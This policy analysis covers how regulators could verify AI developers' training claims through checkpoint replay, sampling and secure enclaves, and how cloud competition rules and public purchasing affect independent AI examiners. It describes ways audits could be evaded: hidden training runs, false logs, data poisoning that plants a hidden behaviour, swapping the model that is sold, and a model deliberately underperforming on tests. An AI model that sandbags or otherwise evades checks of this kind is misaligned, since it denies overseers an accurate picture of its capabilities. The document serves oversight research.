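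*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a government could check a developer's claims about how it trained a model. During training, the developer logs its settings, the order of its data and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). It gives the examiner hashes of all these. The examiner then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats only the training between them, and checks whether this produces the same weights. To protect the developer's secrets, the examiner does this on a neutral set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.

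A dishonest developer could keep a perfect log of a harmless training run and hide another. Shavit therefore proposes that each chip save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments. The developer would have to account for every saved hash in its log, and inspectors would check a sample of the chips. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of around 10^25 operations (the EU's threshold) within 30 days of its end. A cloud provider's records could provide a rougher check, since a bill for much more compute than the log shows would suggest hidden training.

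This part of the plan needs chips with new security features. A developer might still invent a false log that leads to the right weights, and Shavit found no method that provably rules this out.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction f of the segments in a log is false, and the examiner checks k segments at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, so:

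Chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false and the examiner checks 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The formula allows the examiner to pick the same segment twice. Without repeats, the chance of finding at least one false segment is slightly higher. For 10 checks on a run of 200 steps, 10 of them false, the formula gives 40.1%, while *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the exact figure as 40.9%.

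Longer runs need hardly any more checks, so sampling saves the most computing on the largest runs. If the developer divided a run of 10^26 operations (about 130 million chip-hours) into 30,000 equal segments, repeating 300 of them would take 1% of the chip-hours, or 1.3 million. Isambard-AI could supply that in about 10 days if it did nothing else. Shorter segments would further reduce the computing needed for the checks, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints.

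The developer must not know which segments the examiner will choose. In *SciCheck* (2026), the choice depends on a random number, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, that doesn't exist until the developer has committed to its log.

Checking a random sample of training steps is a poor way to detect a small change in a long training run. AISI and its partners found that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model in 80,957 steps. If someone had added one poisoned document to each of 250 steps, checking 300 random steps would have had a 60% chance of finding at least one. If they had put all 250 documents into a single step, which is possible because most steps covered 4.7 million tokens, the chance would have been 0.4%.

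An examiner can try to shorten an audit by focusing on suspicious training steps. Xia and colleagues ranked the steps of a training run by how unusual the developer's records of them looked, and checked the most unusual ones more often. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where the developer had secretly changed a setting. But when the developer had skipped some updates, those steps looked ordinary, and the audit took 38% longer than one with purely random checks.

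### Getting the same answer twice

Replay only works if honest training gives the same result the second time, which it normally doesn't. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that different types of AI chip divide up the work differently, and that two runs with the same data can produce models that give quite different answers. An examiner could accept small differences, but then a cheat could hide a small change in every segment.

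Developers can force the calculations into a fixed order. Xia and colleagues did this while fine-tuning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and reproduced all 2,100 steps they tried down to the last bit. The fixed order made training a 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower. In one 100-step trial, they planted two false records and one skipped update, and ten random checks found one of the false records. However, they trained only a small addition to each model, and the examiner needed the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer.

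Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further by training a model of 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. Anyone can repeat any step of the training on an ordinary computer, including an Apple laptop, and get exactly the same result. Volunteers could divide the steps among themselves and eventually check the whole run, which would solve the problem of the single poisoned step. But the training took about five times as long as usual, and the developer had to publish all the training data. A company that spends billions of dollars on training is unlikely to accept either.

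*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that repeats about 1% of a model's training updates while training is still going on and writes a certificate that outsiders can check with little computation. For models of up to 2 billion parameters, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The fast version runs on the trainer's own machines, and its security assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a deliberately scrambled program. That assumption is reasonable for academics comparing results, but an examiner shouldn't rely on it against a leading AI company.

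*Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the matrix arithmetic of some Nvidia chips exactly on an ordinary processor. If researchers can extend this to the rest of a model's operations, an examiner could check a segment without owning the same chips as the developer.

### From the tested model to the one on sale

A valid proof can support a misleading claim. South and colleagues write that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If a developer ran AISI's cyber tests in an enclave with a low token cap, the signature would be valid, but the score would badly understate what the model can do. Similarly, if a model deliberately did badly in tests, cryptography would confirm only that it had given those answers.

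The developer could also test one model and sell another. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that tests of behaviour can't show that a service runs the expected version. South and colleagues propose letting customers challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the committed weights. By the same sampling formula, if a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

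An enclave can provide continuous evidence that a deployed model has the same weights as the one tested. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that the developer serve its model from an enclave running published software. The software hashes the weights when it loads them, and the chip signs the hash. A customer can then check that this hash matches the one in the signed test result. The hash covers only the weights, so a change to the filters or hidden instructions around the model could still alter its behavior undetected, unless the signed statement includes those as well.

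Even small changes to a model's weights can affect its test results. Schnabl and colleagues' method lets a developer test a compressed model and sell the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from it. In their trial, the compressed model answered 51% of the questions in a knowledge test correctly and the full model 59%, though the two also differed in how much text they could take in. A regulator relying on this record would know where the tested model came from, but not how closely it resembled the one on sale.

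Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware reduce an examiner's need for its own chips and for trust in the developer. The examiner still needs the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can produce a proof about secret weights or load them into an enclave. A developer might be less resistant to the European Commission's demands for access if it could run the test in an enclave, because the weights would never leave its control.

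## Changing the cloud market and public purchasing

An examiner with an open-weight model doesn't need a proof or enclave from the developer, but it does need chips. If it rents them, it also needs another provider to turn to if the first refuses, raises its price or runs out of chips. Competition regulators are trying to make it easier for all cloud customers to change provider. Their measures help an examiner only if it can start work at the new provider before its report is due. A reasonable yardstick is 28 calendar days, equivalent to the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example of enough time for an evaluation. Easier switching does little for tests of closed models, because the developer still controls access to them.

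### What keeps cloud customers in place

Cloud companies usually let customers bring data in for free but charge an "egress fee" to take it out. Moving data out can cost a customer thousands of dollars, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*.

An examiner would rarely pay that much. The 100 week-long runs priced earlier use 200 billion tokens, but only about 2% of those are new text. At roughly 4 bytes per token, the new text takes up 16 GB. The table uses a fee of 9 cents per GB, about Amazon's list price for small volumes.

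| What the examiner takes with it | Size | Egress fee |
|---|---|---|
| New text from 100 week-long runs | 16 GB | $1.44 |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits | 2,000 GB | $180 |
| Values from one hidden layer for all of the new text | 57,000 GB | $5,100 |

The last row assumes a layer of 7,168 numbers, as in Kimi K2, at 2 bytes each. Even that fee is about 2% of what the runs cost. The examiner could also avoid the fee in the middle row by downloading the weights again from wherever the developer published them.

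Proprietary services are a bigger obstacle. Each cloud company has its own tools for storing files, scheduling jobs and controlling who can log in, and software written for one company's tools may not work with another's. The French provider OVHcloud told the UK's competition regulator that such technical differences were "the most important obstacle" to switching (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). Customers also have to retrain staff who know only one company's system.

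An examiner can move a model to another cloud provider fairly easily, but the test environment may be harder to move. A hacking test needs a simulated network of many machines, strict isolation from the internet and a record of everything the agent does. Suppose an examiner built all this with Amazon's tools and two engineers would need six weeks to rebuild it elsewhere. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per engineer per year, the work would cost about $81,000. It would also take two weeks longer than the yardstick.

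Many customers promise to spend a certain amount over several years in return for a discount. If an examiner commits to $3 million over three years and wants to leave after one, it may still owe $2 million. It can open an account with another provider, but it will be paying for both. A commitment that reserves particular chips can also protect an examiner, because the provider then can't give them to someone else. A small examiner should therefore be more willing to commit in return for reserved chips than for a discount.

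Software licences matter least for most tests, since examiners can run open-weight models on free, open-source software. The exception is a simulated company network, which needs Windows machines to be realistic. The UK regulator found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than customers of its own cloud, Azure. *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the Open Cloud Coalition, a lobby group whose members include Google, puts the annual cost to the British public sector at £60 million.

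### The EU Data Act

The Data Act has given cloud customers in the EU a right to switch providers since 12 September 2025. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge switching fees, including egress fees, as Chizhik (2026) explains in *EU Data Act Makes Cloud Portability Mandatory*. A provider can still pass on its costs when a customer uses two clouds side by side. TechRound reports that Google has dropped this charge and that Microsoft charges at cost.

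A customer must give up to two months' notice, and the move should then normally take no more than 30 days, so the whole process takes about three months, according to the news site PYMNTS. A provider can extend the move to up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible.

Three months is far too long to wait for most tests, but an examiner can start using a new provider before leaving the old one. The notice period determines when it can stop paying the old provider, so it is a problem only if the examiner has committed its whole computing budget and can't pay for both.

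The Act is least clear about commitments of this kind. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes that EU legislators have not settled whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only require the provider to transfer its data. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2024), points out that providers may also charge a penalty for leaving early.

Taylor Wessing adds that providers have lighter duties for services used only for testing and evaluation. This refers to trial versions of a cloud service, so an examiner that rents ordinary machines to test an AI model should keep its full rights, but one that relies on a free trial may not.

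The Commission has proposed changing the Act as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital laws. Older contracts for custom-made services would be exempt from most of the switching rules, but Taylor Wessing notes that rented infrastructure, which examiners mostly use, would not be. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still held different positions in June, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

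The Act makes it cheaper to leave a provider. It doesn't oblige any other provider to have 500 chips free.

### British action on Amazon and Microsoft

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an inquiry into cloud services in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of UK customers' cloud spending and had significant market power. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them.

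The CMA's board chose a voluntary approach in March 2026. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the two companies promised. Both would waive egress fees for at least 180 days for customers who are switching, even those moving only one service. They would charge no more than cost for data transfers between clouds that a customer uses together, and would connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

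According to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026), by October both companies had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres to rivals'. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across several clouds and to move whole systems between them. In November it asked software developers for evidence on logins and on Kubernetes, an open-source program that runs packaged software across many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). It will report again in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

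Critics doubt that voluntary promises will last. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, told The Stack that they are "difficult to enforce", but Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the board's decision sensible and pragmatic. Some have also questioned the regulator's independence because its chair, Doug Gurr, used to work for Amazon, though he took no part in the decision.

The steps the companies have already taken would save the examiner in the table a few thousand dollars at most. Easier logins and better support for Kubernetes would help it much more, because they would shorten the six weeks of engineering.

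The CMA has separately proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, and must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)). If that status leads to fairer licence prices, simulated Windows networks would be cheaper to run on clouds other than Microsoft's.

### The EU's gatekeeper rules and planned cloud law

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the most powerful digital companies. They are the first cloud services the law has covered. Neither cloud reached the numerical thresholds that normally bring a company under the law, so the Commission relied on a wider investigation of their size and how hard it is for customers to leave (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*).

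Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with the EU's gatekeeper rules for their cloud services. They will have to let customers move data continuously and in real time, and may not stop customers from switching between software services offered through their clouds. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft has complained that the Commission left out Google.

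Microsoft's complaint is self-interested, but it matters for AI. Google has 14% of the world cloud market, compared with Amazon's 28% and Microsoft's 21%, yet it owns more AI computing power than either. The Commission chose its gatekeepers by their position in cloud services as a whole, most of which don't involve AI chips. A separate inquiry into whether the law suits cloud computing is still open, and Kirkwood notes that few of the law's articles were written for cloud services.

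The Commission also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the act's main aims are to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service is sufficiently protected from foreign control. Parliament and the Council must both approve it (European Parliament, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

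The criteria could help a European examiner choose a provider that an American sanctions order couldn't easily reach. But European companies had only 15% of Europe's cloud market in 2024. If the final law pushed public bodies away from American clouds before European ones had enough AI chips, examiners would have fewer providers to choose from for several years.

### Treating the cloud as a utility

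Governments have long placed special duties on suppliers of services such as electricity and water, because customers need these services and have few suppliers to choose from. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator wants Congress to regulate cloud providers in the same way. Its plan includes data portability, customer identity checks and limits on ownership by foreign adversaries, but the most important parts for examiners are a duty of neutrality and a ban on combining certain businesses.

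A neutrality rule would require a cloud company to serve similar customers on similar terms. The Policy Accelerator says that when chips were scarce, cloud companies gave priority to large firms they had invested in over smaller start-ups. The rule would bar companies from doing this, and from turning an examiner away because they disliked a report.

However, a provider that treats all customers equally will still make an examiner wait six weeks for 500 chips if everyone else waits that long. A right to priority would help the examiner more. American telephone companies already have to repair lines for certain emergency services before other customers' lines. A similar rule could make each large cloud company provide up to 500 chips within a week, at its normal price. For Google, that would be about 0.01% of its AI computing power. Of the changes to the cloud market considered here, only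 a priority rule would guarantee an alternative in time, but it isn't part of the Policy Accelerator's outline, and Congress has not enacted the other changes.

### Separating clouds from AI developers

Structural separation would bar a company from owning both a cloud business and an AI developer. The US Congress imposed a similar rule on railways in 1906, prohibiting them from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that also owned coal mines could charge rival mines more or delay their shipments.

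Separating cloud providers from AI developers would remove one of a provider's reasons to care about an examiner's findings. Google would have to split its cloud business from Google DeepMind, and a strict version of the rule would also require Google and Amazon to sell their shares in Anthropic. But a cloud company with no shares in a developer can still depend on it as a customer. If a bad report hurt Anthropic's sales, the companies that rent chips to it would suffer too.

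Separation would also take years. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company broke up in 1984. An examiner would gain nothing in the meantime, and afterwards there might be no more spare chips than before. Separation could still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as fairer competition among developers.

### The case for milder remedies

In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) argue against sweeping intervention. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators supported the project, though the paper says that none of them is responsible for its contents.

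Meyers and Bourreau find that many developers are raising money and releasing models, and that the cost of entering the market keeps falling. They think the largest cloud companies have so far done more good than harm by giving small developers money and computing power. Breaking those ties could therefore reduce competition among developers. They accept that lock-in could become a serious problem, and want regulators to act on specific, well-documented harms.

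Their sponsors would benefit from this conclusion, but one of their arguments applies well to examiners. Developers increasingly need computing to adapt and run finished models, and smaller cloud companies without enormous data centres can supply it. Examiners' tests are mostly this kind of work, so they can use a company with a few thousand chips, which is too few to train a leading model.

Competition alone may not make an examiner independent, though. Ten cloud companies could compete on price while all owning shares in the developer being examined. Meyers and Bourreau ask whether developers have enough choice, but an examiner also needs a provider with no stake in the result. They note that the largest clouds have an even larger share of AI developers' business than of other customers' business, so the providers with the most AI chips may also have the strongest ties to developers.

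### Supervising cloud companies as critical suppliers

Because banks rely on the same few cloud companies, EU financial regulators have gained direct powers over those companies. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical to finance. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

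A supervisor can demand documents from a critical supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If the supplier obstructs this, the supervisor can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. A company with a turnover of €200 billion could owe up to about €5.5 million a day, or almost €1 billion in all. The recommendations aren't binding, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using a supplier that ignores them.

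DORA also requires banks to have a tested plan for leaving each supplier of important services. Their contracts must include the right to audit the supplier and a transition period in which it keeps providing the service.

A similar law for AI examination could let a supervisor check for quiet obstruction. The supervisor could read a provider's booking records to see whether it had moved an examiner down the queue, and could check who had opened the examiner's files. The law could also require a provider to keep serving an examiner until a test ends.

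Such powers would work mainly as a deterrent. Under DORA, a supplier has at least 30 days to comply before daily fines begin, which is longer than the yardstick. An inspector who proves in March that a provider delayed a test in January can't recover the lost time. The guaranteed transition period would be more useful during a test, because the examiner could finish on the machines it already had.

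### Buying with less exposure

A public body can protect itself through its own purchasing without waiting for new laws. The most useful step is to sign contracts with several providers before it needs them. Suppose each provider has a 60% chance of having 500 chips free in a given week. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n providers can help is:

Chance of finding chips = 1 − 0.4^n

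That gives 60% with one provider, 84% with two and 94% with three. The real gain would be smaller, because a worldwide shortage affects all providers at once. An examiner should also choose providers with different interests. For a test of an Anthropic model, at least one provider should have no ties to Anthropic, so that provider could not be Amazon or Google.

A contract with a second provider is useful only if the examiner's tests will run on that provider's cloud. An examiner can package its software so that it doesn't depend on one company's tools, use open-source programs to run the models, and keep a copy of its tests and results outside any one cloud. AISI already publishes Inspect, its main testing software, under an open licence, and it works with models from many developers. The examiner should also rehearse the move, which could cut the time it takes from six weeks to a few days.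 AISI's cyber suite with the low token cap costs at most about $1,100 to run, so a rehearsal every three months would cost at most about $4,400 a year in tokens, plus staff time.

Exit clauses should cover what the Data Act leaves uncertain. An examiner could ask for the right to end a commitment early without penalty if the provider refuses service or buys a stake in a developer under examination. The clauses should also require the provider to help move the data and to give notice before cutting off service. The standard terms for cloud contracts that the European Commission published in November 2025 could serve as a starting point, though the law firm Bird & Bird notes that they are not binding.

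Governments can also deepen this reliance through their own purchasing. The British government has a five-year agreement with Microsoft that gives public bodies discounts on Azure and other products, according to Kirkwood. Such discounts may make it hard for an examiner inside a ministry to justify paying more for a second provider. The ministry should treat the difference as the cost of having an alternative. If an examiner spent 20% of a $1 million computing budget with a second provider that charged 25% more, it would pay $40,000 more than the first provider would charge for the same work.

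Contracts should also include a right to publish. The provider would agree not to restrict what the examiner reports about any model, including the provider's own and those of companies it has invested in. The provider could have ten working days to point out security risks or factual errors, but could not delay the report after that. The examiner needs the same clause in any agreement with a developer for access to a closed model, where the pressure to withhold findings is stronger.

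An examiner that spends $1 million a year can't easily make Amazon or Microsoft accept such terms, but its government is a far larger customer. If the British government put the clause in its central agreements with cloud companies, AISI would have the right to publish without bargaining for it.
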